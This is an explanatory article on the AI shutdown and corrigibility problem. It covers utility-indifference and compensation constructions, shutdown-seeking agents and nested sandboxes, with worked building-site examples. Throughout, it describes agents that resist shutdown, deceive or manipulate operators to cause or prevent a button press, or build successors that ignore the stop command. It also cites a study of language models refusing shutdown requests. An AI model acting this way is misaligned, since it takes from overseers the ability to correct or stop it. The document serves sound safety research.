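# Combining Objectives in an Agent That People Can Redirect: No Incentive to Control the Switch, Lasting Updatability and Accurate Beliefs

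## An agent whose objective people can switch

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. The people who build one will sometimes want to change its objective after it has started work, because they specified it badly or because they want the system to stop. With ordinary software, they can edit a file or cut the power. Changing the objective becomes a research problem once the agent can foresee the change and act beforehand. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its operators, including shutdown and changes to its objective.

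In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues posed a narrow version of this problem. Suppose an agent has two objectives and people can switch it from one to the other. How should a designer combine these objectives so that the agent has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch, is motivated to stay open to later changes, and has reasonable beliefs about how its actions relate to the switch? Taylor and her co-authors knew of no combination that met all three conditions. The standard example is a shutdown button. The agent should do its task until the button is pressed, and then shut down.

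### Why a maximiser resists a change of objective

The usual way to write down an objective is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. A single scale lets the agent weigh conflicting goals. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers, and so has to decide how much checkers is worth a given amount of chess.

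An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it ranks actions by expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the general form, which in the notation used here reads:

E[U; A] = Σ_W U(W) · P_A(W)

Here W ranges over the possible outcomes, and P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that the agent does A. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret this supposition. Evidential decision theorists use the conditional probability of W given A, while causal decision theorists use the probability that W would come about if the agent were to do A. The difference matters when an agent's action is evidence about the switch as well as a cause of it.

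Only the ordering of expected utilities affects what the agent does, so its behavior stays the same if a designer multiplies its utility function by a positive number or adds a constant. This freedom to rescale becomes a problem when an agent combines two utility functions, because nothing determines how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other.

Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of some function U, then learns that its builders meant to give it a different function, V, and intend to correct the mistake. The agent uses U to compare a future in which a capable agent goes on promoting U with one in which the same agent promotes V. For most choices of U, the future without the correction scores higher, so the agent has a reason to prevent the correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that this can also give the agent a reason to deceive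 its builders. The reason remains even if the agent fully understands what they intended, because their intentions affect how it ranks outcomes only if U depends on them.

Resistance to shutdown follows in the same way. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. The machine can't play chess while it is off, so its goal gives it a reason to avoid being off, even if it has no fear of death or love of power. The abstract posted in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes such tendencies as present "unless explicitly counteracted".

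The argument depends on how the agent evaluates its own future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled agents that can rewrite their own utility function at every step, and compared three ways of calculating value:

- If the agent scores each future moment by whatever function it will hold at that moment, its best move is to install a function that gives every situation full marks.
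- If it scores the future by its current function but ignores how the rewrite will alter its later behaviour, it is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident, with bad results.
- If it scores the future by its current function and also foresees the effect on its behaviour, it makes only those modifications that leave its later actions optimal by the original function.

Goal preservation thus holds for agents that look ahead and judge outcomes by their current utility function. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent will resist designers who want to repair a badly specified utility function. Their theorem covers only changes that the agent makes itself, but the same reasoning applies to changes made by designers. Many learning systems do not meet the theorem's assumptions. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the assumptions fail for reinforcement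 learners (systems that learn from reward) that have no model of their environment, and for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that does not predict how a self-modification would change its later policy.

Philosophers have questioned how general the tendency is. Gallow imagines an agent with randomly drawn desires that can either keep them or take on new ones that will certainly lead it to choose prize *a* over prize *b*. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it likes better, whereas changing them gets it only *a*. Gallow concludes that the agent keeps its desires more than half the time, and exactly two thirds of the time with three independent draws from the same distribution. He calls desire preservation the most plausible item on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of common instrumental goals, though he rejects most of the others. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the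 same work, Gallow describes an exception, an agent whose sole goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Each push of the left button changes its goal to pushing the right one, and each push of the right button changes it back, so the agent serves its original goal best by letting the goal change.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a deeper objection, that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail at any goal it still has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the desire overnight unless she takes steps to keep it. She takes none. She paints on the first day, and on the second she no longer has a goal to fail at. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic replied that she goes wrong when she declines to protect the goal, because she still has it then and knowingly prevents its achievement. This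 dispute is about what rationality requires of agents in general. The design settles the question for an agent built to maximise the expected value of its present function over the whole future, because that agent uses today's function to evaluate the second day too.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that self-preservation helps with many goals but denies that this implies much about catastrophe. An agent's goals may also include respect for what people want, and such an agent could on balance prefer to comply. This argument seems right, and it limits what one can predict about an arbitrary future system. It does less to remove the design problem, which arises because the builders cannot be sure they specified such a goal correctly.

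The problem also arises in practice. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports 63,000 tests in which seven language models were sent shutdown requests in the middle of computing tasks. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of tests in three settings, with a high of 11.7 per cent for one model. Some refusals came after the model had verified the request.

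### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a_1. People then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, from which it learns whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a_2. The agent assigns each observation a probability, p(o; a_1), that depends on the first action. This dependence represents the agent's influence over the switch. For instance, if the agent hides a fault from its operators, the probability of a press goes down.

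The agent maximises a utility function U(a_1, o, a_2), which it can do by working backwards. It finds the best second action for each combination of first action and observation, and then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given how it will behave later:

A_2(a_1, o) = the a_2 that maximises U(a_1, o, a_2)

A_1 = the a_1 that maximises Σ_o p(o; a_1) · U(a_1, o, A_2(a_1, o))

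The builders start with two functions. The normal function, U_N, is their first attempt at stating what they want. The button exists because U_N may contain errors. The shutdown function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The builders' task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single function, U.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the switch and U_S if somebody does. But the agent will usually expect more utility in one case than in the other, which gives it a reason to steer towards the better one. A larger reward for shutdown weakens the motive to resist, but past some point it gives the agent a motive to cause its own shutdown. Utility indifference constructions try to balance the two cases.

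Soares and colleagues reject the alternative of penalizing the agent for deceiving its operators or blocking the button, because the agent would still gain from influencing its operators and would now also gain from finding ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers compare adding such penalties to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They want a design in which the incentive to influence operators never arises.

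U_S must depend on the earlier action a_1 as well as the final action, because the agent may have used a_1 to create a successor, meaning any subagent, program or later version of itself. That successor could keep running after the original hardware has stopped. For a single machine with no successor, it might be enough for U_S to depend on whether the machine turned itself off at the last step.

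For most purposes, three numbers describe a first action a_1: the probability q(a_1) that somebody presses the button after it, the expected value v_N(a_1) of U_N if nobody presses, and the expected value v_S(a_1) of U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues chose this model because it is small enough to prove things about, and they do not expect anyone to build such a button into a real system.

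### The conditions, in words and in the model

Taylor and colleagues wrote their conditions after reviewing three earlier attempts to combine objectives, by Armstrong (2010), Soares and colleagues (2015), and Orseau and Armstrong (2016). They considered all three far from satisfactory.

The no-incentive condition is that the agent "has no incentive to cause or prevent a shift in objective function". In the model, this means the agent must value two first actions equally if they have the same v_N and the same v_S, even if their press probabilities differ. An agent that meets this condition and cares about U_N at all will not give up any U_N merely to make a press more or less likely. This covers only the overall probability of a press, but a press can also be correlated with other news. Suppose the observation includes the result of a coin flip, and the agent does badly on tails. The agent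 could arrange for presses to happen on tails without changing their overall probability, which is known as managing the news. In its strongest form, the condition therefore requires the agent to be indifferent to the probability of a press given each piece of other news.

The updatability condition asks that the agent have an incentive to preserve its ability to update its objective. In the model, if two first actions have the same v_N and the same press probability (above zero), the agent must prefer the one with the higher v_S. This is a minimum, because keeping successors responsive usually takes some time or computing power, so a useful agent must also accept some loss in v_N for the sake of v_S. Soares and colleagues leave open how much loss it should accept. They note that "at all costs" would be a poor answer, since the agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking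 that it can shut down. If the two functions share a scale, one natural benchmark is to weigh each side by its probability, so that the agent accepts a loss of ε in v_N for a gain of δ in v_S whenever q · δ exceeds (1 − q) · ε. The original wording also covers second and third changes of objective, which a model with a single switch can represent only through successors that ignore the switch.

The accurate-belief condition requires the agent to act on reasonable beliefs about how its actions relate to the mechanism that changes its objective. In the model, the agent must choose its first action using the probabilities p(o; a_1) that its evidence supports. Storing those probabilities is not enough, because the agent may not use them when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent whose model of the world includes self-modification can still optimise a value function that leaves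 it out. Similarly, an agent whose model includes a button that changes its objective can optimise a value function that leaves out the button.

This condition matters in practice because an agent that acts on false probabilities will accept bad gambles. Taylor and colleagues also rule out, for all the problems on their agenda, any solution that depends on a system's ignorance of a fact it could discover. But the condition needs careful handling, because expected utility depends only on products of probability and utility. The same choices can therefore look like accurate belief combined with an odd utility function, or like false belief combined with a plain one. To apply the condition, one has to stipulate in advance that U_N and U_S express what the agent should care about in each case.

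### The earlier list of five, and what the conditions leave out

Soares and colleagues had set five requirements for the combined function U:

1. The agent shuts down after a press.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It creates successors only insofar as they too obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

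The no-incentive condition combines the requirements about preventing and causing a button press. The updatability condition corresponds to the requirement about successors, but also covers maintaining the button and changes of objective other than shutdown. The three conditions don't include actual shutdown after a press because they assume that the switch works. No requirement on the list corresponds to accurate beliefs, but a criticism in the same paper is that one variant of utility indifference makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs. Taylor and colleagues seem to have turned this criticism into a condition.

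The three conditions do not require the agent to be competent at its task. An agent that spent all its time looking after its own button could satisfy them and do no useful work. Any fair test of a construction therefore also has to include the requirement to maximise U_N.

The ban on causing a press is also open to dispute. Thorstad drops it from his version of the problem because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that badly wants the button pressed but cannot reach it, and so might deliberately do harm to frighten its operators into pressing it. Both points are sound. The condition as Taylor and colleagues state it guards against this harmful behavior, but it also rules out the helpful encouragement Thorstad describes.

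It is also hard to specify what "shut down" means. The model takes U_S as given, which Soares and colleagues concede is unrealistic. A program on one computer can save its state and cut the power, but an agent halfway through putting up a building has no such simple way to stop. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, and if it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. An instruction to dispose of dangerous materials before stopping is easy to follow literally in ways nobody intended. Even a perfect method of combining U_N and U_S would inherit every error in U_S. Corrigibility in the broad sense also requires an agent to repair broken safety measures and not to deceive its operators, but the three conditions address these requirements only where the switch is involved.

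### An example with four plans

A small numerical case makes it possible to compare constructions. An agent runs a building site, with a shutdown button in the hands of its operators. U_S pays 5 for a complete shutdown, in which everything the agent controls comes to a halt, and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses among four plans as its first action:

| Plan | U_N if nobody presses | Probability of a press | U_S if somebody presses |
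|---|---|---|---|
| Work plainly | 10 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Discourage pressing | 9 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Provoke pressing | 9 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Build a successor that ignores the button | 10.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The agent can discourage a press by reassuring its operators and hiding what might alarm them, or provoke one by alarming them. Both plans take the same effort and reduce U_N by 1 unit in exchange for changing the probability of a press, which the first lowers from 0.3 to 0.05 and the second raises to 0.9. An agent that prefers either plan to plain work violates the no-incentive condition.

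The successor plan adapts a case from Soares and colleagues. The agent writes the software that controls the heavy machinery and saves a little time by leaving out the stop command. This gains 0.1 in U_N, but the machinery keeps running if somebody presses the button. By the benchmark above, the expected loss is 1.5 (5 with probability 0.3), while the expected gain is 0.07 (0.1 with probability 0.7). An agent that builds this successor instead of working plainly fails the updatability condition under any reasonable view of what a working switch is worth.

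The operators want the agent to choose plain work, but it could do so while using the wrong press probabilities. To tell whether it meets the accurate-belief condition, one has to check that its calculation uses the figures 0.3, 0.05, 0.9 and 0.3. The payment of 5 is arbitrary. If it were 50, U_S would express the same preferences about shutdown, but a combined function could rank the four plans differently.

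## Compensating the agent so that it does not care about the switch

The plain combination uses U_N without a press and U_S after one. When the agent chooses its first action it does not yet know which function will apply, so it weights each by its probability:

E[U; a_1] = (1 − q(a_1)) · v_N(a_1) + q(a_1) · v_S(a_1)

On the building site, plain work is worth 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 5 = 8.5 and discouraging a press is worth 0.95 · 9 + 0.05 · 5 = 8.8, so the agent discourages a press. If the designers raise the payoff for a complete shutdown from 5 to 15, plain work is worth 11.5 and provoking a press is worth 14.4, so the agent provokes a press.

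| Plan | Shutdown pays 5 | Shutdown pays 8 | Shutdown pays 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work plainly | 8.5 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Discourage pressing | 8.8 | 8.95 | 9.3 |
| Provoke pressing | 5.4 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Build a successor that ignores the button | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

The plain combination fails only the no-incentive condition. It meets the other two because it uses the true press probabilities and ranks a plan higher when v_S is higher. A payoff of 8 produces the right choice, which raises the question of whether designers could just pick a good payoff.

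### Why no fixed payoff stays balanced

Soares and colleagues proved that both failures are general. Take a default action with press probability q, and a manipulative action that costs χ in U_N and lowers the probability of a press by δ. Let c be the payoff for a complete shutdown, and let v_N be the value of the manipulative action if nobody presses. Compared with the default, manipulation is worth

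δ · (v_N − c) − (1 − q) · χ

The agent gets v_N instead of c in the extra cases where it has averted a press, and it loses χ in the cases where nobody would have pressed anyway. This gives Theorem 1: the agent prefers to manipulate if c is below v_N − (1 − q)χ/δ. For discouraging a press on the building site, the threshold is 9 − 0.7/0.25 = 6.2. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where an action loses the agent χ and raises the probability of a press by δ. The agent takes this action if c is above v_N + (1 − q)χ/δ. For provoking a press, the threshold is 9 + 0.7/0.6, or about 10.2.

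Some actions of this form are innocent. For example, an agent might take extra care to make a successor obey shutdown commands, and so reassure its operators. But the agent has the same motive to take manipulative actions of this form.

The two thresholds move closer together as the agent loses less utility by manipulating people. If discouraging or provoking a press lowered its utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the agent would choose plain work only for payoffs between about 9.6 and 10.0. As this loss approaches zero, the payoff has to match what the agent expects from U_N if nobody presses. For the simplest case, without successors, Soares and colleagues therefore set the payoff to the highest U_N the agent could reach without a press.

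Designers may not know that value when they build the agent, and it will change afterwards. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery. It now expects much more from U_N than from shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent a press. Suppose the designers of the building agent fix the payoff at 8, and the agent then wins a contract that doubles every figure for U_N. Discouraging a press is now worth 17.5, compared with 16.4 for plain work. If a supplier instead goes bankrupt and every figure for U_N halves, provoking a press is worth 7.65, compared with 5.9 for plain work.

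Thornley (2024) proved three theorems in *The shutdown problem* that extend the difficulty beyond comparing two payoffs. One of them, as Thorstad restates it, concerns an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. If the agent's preferences satisfy six conditions, it will reliably prevent a press whenever it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause a press whenever it prefers what it expects to happen with one. Most of the conditions are familiar, such as transitive preferences and planning by working backwards. The most specific is that the agent does not mind whether it has tampered with the button, as long as the results are the same.

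Thorstad questions how much follows from this when people can ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing would go badly, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that respects people's wishes would also mind having tampered with the button after such a request. Both points are fair, but they help only if U_N already gives weight to the right things.

### Agents that want to be shut down

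One response is to accept one side of the imbalance and build agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, as Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. To get useful work from such an agent, operators keep shutdown out of its reach, for example by locking the button in a safe with a cryptographic code, and grant shutdown in return for finished tasks. If the agent learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off before it uses the skill on anything else, so the goal also serves as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

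Goldstein and Robinson also think this goal is easier to teach than most. Trainers can put a shutdown button in the training environment and reward the agent whenever it presses the button. Once the agent has shut down, it cannot keep trying to make sure it succeeded. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can always become slightly more confident by recounting them or making spares, and it may use more and more resources doing so.

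The main objection is that the agent will manipulate people into switching it off. An agent that counts only U_S, with a payoff of 5, values the four plans at 1.5, 0.25, 4.5 and 0, so it provokes a press. To get plain work from it, the operators would have to raise the probability of shutdown after plain work above the 0.9 that follows provocation. Goldstein and Robinson reply that manipulation shows a flaw in the agent's surroundings, which designers can correct. If an agent produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, it ends up switched off, and the designers can change its incentives before they try again. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest a slow shutdown for misbehaviour, in which the operators cut the agent's computing power until it can do almost nothing but is still running. Alternatively, developers could use shutdown-seeking agents only to test their methods and give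 the agents they release other goals, but they would then lose the tripwire after release.

This reply is convincing when the misbehaviour does little damage, but less so when the agent controls heavy machinery, because its first failure may hurt somebody. Slow shutdown also requires operators to respond slowly to the behaviour that gives them most reason to hurry, and a capable agent could predict that they will act quickly instead.

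In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) tries to close this gap by giving the agent a primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of being helpful if it fails at that. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. Developers make the outer one as strong as they can. They make the inner one deliberately weak, so that an agent with any ability that would worry them can escape it, and they put a simple shutdown button just outside it. For instance, the inner sandbox could open if the agent visits a certain public website even once, or if it solves a set of puzzles about what other people believe. If these puzzles are easier than manipulating a real operator, an agent that could frighten its operators can get itself shut down more quickly by solving them.

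The developers have to think of every dangerous ability in advance for this to work. Conitzer makes the requirements explicit in an informal theorem with four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some strictly lower level is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI breaks out and presses the button at once.
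- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

These assumptions imply, by a short proof, that nobody ever creates an AI at the dangerous level. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and gives reasons to doubt them. An agent trained to complete every objective it receives might delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task. After a shutdown, people might strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. They might also come to depend on a system that works well for years before it reaches the button.

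Shutdown-seeking agents violate the no-incentive condition by design. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that such an agent may also resist people who try to remove its shutdown goal, so the approach is of little use for switching an agent between two working objectives. They accept that carefully balancing U_N and U_S would avoid manipulation, but object that the precise weighting would be considerably harder to build into an AI than a plain desire for shutdown.

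### The compensation term

If a fixed payoff drifts out of balance, the payoff has to follow the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues adapted a technique from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong that does this. They leave U_N as it is if nobody presses, and add a compensation term, f(a_1), to U_S if somebody does:

U = U_N if nobody presses

U = U_S + f(a_1) if somebody presses

They choose f so that, whatever its first action, the agent expects the same from both cases:

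E[U_N | no press; a_1] = E[U_S + f(a_1) | press; a_1]

Once the agent has chosen a_1, f(a_1) is a fixed number and comes out of the expectation. Therefore:

f(a_1) = E[U_N | no press; a_1] − E[U_S | press; a_1] = v_N(a_1) − v_S(a_1)

The first term, v_N(a_1), gives the agent the value it would expect if the switch were not pressed, so it has no reason to prevent a press. Subtracting v_S(a_1) removes the value it expects from shutdown, so it has no reason to cause one. Armstrong's online essay *Proper value learning through indifference* describes this exchange under the heading "Pay and be paid". Both expectations are defined only if pressing and not pressing the switch each have nonzero probability.

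The definition looks circular. To work out v_N and v_S, one has to know which second action the agent will take. The agent picks its second action to maximise U, and U contains f. But f(a_1) is the same for every second action, and adding the same number to every option does not change which option is best. After a press, the agent's choice is therefore

A_2(a_1, o) = the a_2 that maximises U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) = the a_2 that maximises U_S(a_1, o, a_2)

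One can find the best second actions from U_N and U_S alone, use them to calculate v_N and v_S, and then subtract to get f.

The same line proves Theorem 3 of Soares and colleagues, that an agent observing a press chooses its second action exactly as a maximiser of U_S would. Compensation does not weaken obedience, because the agent can no longer affect the amount by the time it chooses this action.

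Theorem 4 concerns the first action. If v_N is higher for one action than for another, the agent prefers it, whatever the press probabilities. To prove this, split the expected utility into the two cases:

E[U; a_1] = (1 − q) · v_N + q · (v_S + f)

= (1 − q) · v_N + q · (v_S + v_N − v_S)

= v_N

The press probability q no longer appears, so the agent meets the basic form of the no-incentive condition. It will not give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely.

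| Plan | Compensation if shutdown pays 5 | Compensation if shutdown pays 15 | Expected value in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work plainly | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| Discourage pressing | 4 | −6 | 9 |
| Provoke pressing | 4 | −6 | 9 |
| Build a successor that ignores the button | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The payoff for shutdown no longer affects the first action. Designers can multiply U_S by a positive number or add a constant to it, and f offsets the change, so they do not need to decide how much a unit of U_S is worth in units of U_N. A lottery win does no harm either, as long as f takes account of it, because it raises the value of both cases equally.

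The cancellation also has a drawback, because the agent now ranks the successor plan first. The term f compensates for whatever that plan loses in U_S, and the agent chooses its first action as a maximiser of U_N would if it were certain that nobody would press the switch.

The payment has to be based on the right comparison. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), examines a naive version that, on shutdown, pays the agent what it would expect to receive after reaching the state with the button. This agent can still gain by avoiding that state or by becoming an agent without a button. Carey then considers paying it what it would expect if it avoided shutdown, which is closer to f. The objection is that an agent kept exactly indifferent often has no defined choice, since several actions tie for best.

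Theorem 4 leaves ties open. If discouraging a press did not lower U_N, the agent might or might not do it. The theorem also implies that any reduction in U_N breaks the tie in favour of leaving the button alone, and designers can often arrange such a reduction. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a simulated agent that makes cars and can press or disable its own stop button. With a compensation term in place, the agent is indifferent to both actions as long as it makes the same number of cars. The paper proposes building the button so that pressing or disabling it would use up substantial physical resources, which the agent would rather use to make cars. Designers can also add a penalty to the normal objective for any object that enters a safety zone around the agent's computer and receiver.

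### From a detonator to a general change of values

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a different scenario, in which a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would first take control of the explosives or the person, and then defect. Its designers could make it indifferent by giving destruction the same utility as successful defection. But they would need to know how much utility the AI gets from defection, and if they knew that, they would simply set the utility of defection to zero or below.

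Armstrong's solution was to attach the indifference to a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, which comes out as 1 or 0. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement, and call this group E. Let E_1 be the worlds in the group where X = 1, and E_0 those where X = 0. If U(E_1) and U(E_0) are the expected utilities of the two halves, the new utility function v equals the old function u everywhere except in E_1, where

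v = u − U(E_1) + U(E_0)

Like the compensation term, this subtracts one amount and adds another. The average of v is now the same in both halves of every group. Nothing the AI learns before the measurement can rule out one half of a group and leave the other, so its earlier decisions do not depend on the probability that X = 1. The operators can then wire the explosives to go off if X = 1, and make X = 1 very likely. They can do all this without understanding u or defining defection.

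Armstrong pointed out two weaknesses. First, the formula divides zero by zero if the AI works out that X = 0 is impossible, so a quantum measurement with a constant probability is safer than a coin toss. Second, an AI that rewrites itself might not keep the correction. A later version could carry the correction forward unaltered, because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but Armstrong could not show that the AI would always choose such a version.

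As an alternative to utility indifference, people had suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong (2015) rejected this in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* because the concept is hard to define and because false beliefs in a potential superintelligence could have dangerous and unpredictable effects. Utility indifference changes the AI's values and leaves its beliefs alone.

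The 2015 paper extends the method from destruction to any change of utility function. Suppose the agent maximises u and receives a signal to change to v. The signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through and very rarely blocks it for good. Write u → v for the event that the change goes through, and u → u for the event that it fails. On receiving the signal, the agent adopts the utility function

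U = v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u) + C

where C collects the constants from earlier changes. The agent pays what it expects to get from v and receives what it would have expected from u. Armstrong proved that it acts as a pure maximiser of u before the change and a pure maximiser of v after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The method requires that the agent can only produce bounded amounts of utility.

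The rule also covers a series of changes, because the constants accumulate. Each change leaves the expected value of U unchanged, so at the start the agent expects as much as if it were going to keep its first utility function forever. Taylor and colleagues asked for an agent that stays open to second and third changes, and under this rule the agent is at least indifferent to them.

Armstrong's comparison differs slightly from that of Soares and colleagues. They compare a press with no press. A short note by Armstrong, *indifference utility functions*, rewrites the 2015 rule for a button, and both of its expectations assume that somebody has pressed:

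C = E(u | press, change fails) − E(v | press, change goes through)

Here C is the whole compensation. The agent is indifferent between a press that works and one blocked by a rare fault. The two formulas can give different values when a press tends to coincide with other good or bad news.

### Compensation over many time steps

In 2017 Armstrong brought these results under one formula. Suppose an agent has the reward function R_0 and follows the policy π_0, a rule that tells it what to do after each possible history. People want to change it to the reward R_1 and the policy π_1. According to Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, the agent will neither resist nor cause the change if it receives

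V(R_0 | π_0) − V(R_1 | π_1)

where V is the agent's own estimate of the reward it can expect.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, worked this out for an agent that acts and observes over many time steps. They wanted what they call a seamless transition. The agent should maximise one reward function, R, up to time t, planning for the long term as if R would last, and then maximise another, R'. Just after time t it receives a single corrective reward, which depends on the history h so far:

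C(h) = V*(R, h) − V(R', π, h)

V*(R, h) is the most the agent could expect from R after that history, and V(R', π, h) is what it expects from R' under π, the policy it will actually follow. Since the agent calculates both values from the actual history, the correction accounts for any windfall or loss before time t.

They proved that this gives the intended behaviour. After time t the agent has already received C, so it can only affect R' and maximises that. At an earlier time it looks forward to the total of R' and C:

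E[V(R', π, h)] + E[V*(R, h)] − E[V(R', π, h)] = E[V*(R, h)]

The terms for R' cancel, leaving the value of R if the agent follows its policy up to time t and acts perfectly for R afterwards. The agent maximises this value by acting perfectly for R from the start. This proof assumes that the change happens at a known time. If people can press a button at any step, f needs both of its parts for every possible partial history, as Soares and colleagues note.

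Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of a robot at an event to show why a correction is needed. The robot first decides who gets a wristband, which should go only to guests old enough to drink, and then it serves drinks. Half of the guests are old enough, and the robot's impression of a guest is right two times out of three. A human checks one guest in a hundred, fixes any mistake and deducts 1 point from the robot for it. When serving drinks, the robot earns 1 point for each guest it serves who has a wristband and loses 1 for each who doesn't.

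If the robot simply adds up the two rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, because it expects this to earn 0.99 points per guest, against about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough. The corrective reward cancels what the robot would gain at the second stage from the extra wristbands, so only the fines affect its choice at the first stage. These average 1/200 of a point if it gives everyone a wristband and 1/300 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. The robot therefore chooses the second option, and afterwards serves whoever has a wristband.

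The general formula also covers people who override an agent's actions without changing its reward. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will do the best thing next, whatever it really does. An override therefore leaves its estimates alone, and the compensation is zero. Sarsa, a related algorithm, learns from the action that actually comes next, so overrides would distort its estimates. Armstrong and O'Rourke correct each affected update by

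α · γ · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a')]

Here s is the state the agent has reached, a is the action it would have taken there, and a' is the action people made it take. Q is the agent's estimate of an action's value, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on future rewards. With this correction, Sarsa learns as if nobody had intervened.

Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that all these calculations must use the agent's own model of the world, even where it is wrong. On the building site, suppose the designers work out f from their own forecasts instead, and the result is too low by e for every plan. The agent then loses e whenever somebody presses, so it will give up anything less than e times the drop in probability to make a press less likely. Discouraging a press means giving up 1 and lowers the probability by 0.25, so an error of less than 4 does no harm. If the same manipulation meant giving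 up only 0.1, an error of more than 0.4 would be enough to make the agent choose it.

Even an exact correction has a weakness. An agent that deleted C from its own program would neither gain nor lose any expected reward, so it has no reason to leave the correction in place. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward:

C(h) = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε) · V(R', π, h)

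The agent keeps a small share, ε, of what it expects from R', which makes the arrangement more stable but its behaviour before the change somewhat worse. For the building site, each plan is then worth v_N + q · ε · v_S. With ε = 0.1 and a shutdown payoff of 5, plain work is worth 10.15 and overtakes the successor plan at 10.1. But the agent now slightly prefers being shut down, and would give up as much as 0.3 in U_N to provoke a press. The scale of U_S also matters again, since with a shutdown payoff of 50, provoking a press would be worth 13.5, against 11.5 for plain work.

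## Whether the agent keeps the switch working

With a compensation term, the agent on the building site assigns a value of 10 to plain work and 10.1 to building the successor that ignores the button, so it builds the successor.

### Any gain outweighs any loss

Soares and colleagues proved that the result does not depend on these numbers. Take two first actions, a and b, where a is better if nobody presses and b is better if somebody does:

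ε = v_N(a) − v_N(b) > 0

δ = v_S(b) − v_S(a) > 0

According to their Theorem 6, the compensated agent prefers a, however small ε and however large δ. This follows because the agent values each first action at v_N (Theorem 4), and v_N is higher for a.

The compensation shows where the loss goes. Since f = v_N − v_S, switching from b to a changes it by

f(a) − f(b) = [v_N(a) − v_N(b)] + [v_S(b) − v_S(a)] = ε + δ

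After a press, the agent that chose a gets δ less from U_S but ε + δ more in compensation, so it gains ε overall even if the machinery fails to stop. On the building site, the compensation rises from 5 to 10.1, which makes up for the loss of 5 and adds 0.1. If a complete shutdown were worth 5,000, the compensation for plain work would be −4,990, and the agent would still build the successor to gain 0.1.

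When ε is zero, the agent is indifferent to whether the switch keeps working. It therefore fails even the minimal updatability condition, which only requires it to keep the switch working when doing so has no downside. It also fails this condition for any hardware it acquires, any process it starts and any part of its own code that it rewrites.

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their requirements. A pure maximiser of U_N would leave out the stop command, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the switch is pressed must do the same. They expected this to be harder to repair than managing the news, because the balancing works by compensating the agent for what it loses in U_S.

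### The minus sign in front of U_S

The offset Armstrong first proposed is the most the agent could expect from U_N minus the most it could expect from U_S, so anything that lowers U_S raises the offset. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein raised a related objection to this offset for an agent that makes several decisions in a row and recalculates the offset as its prospects change. Such an agent can treat future recalculations in two ways, and both cause problems.

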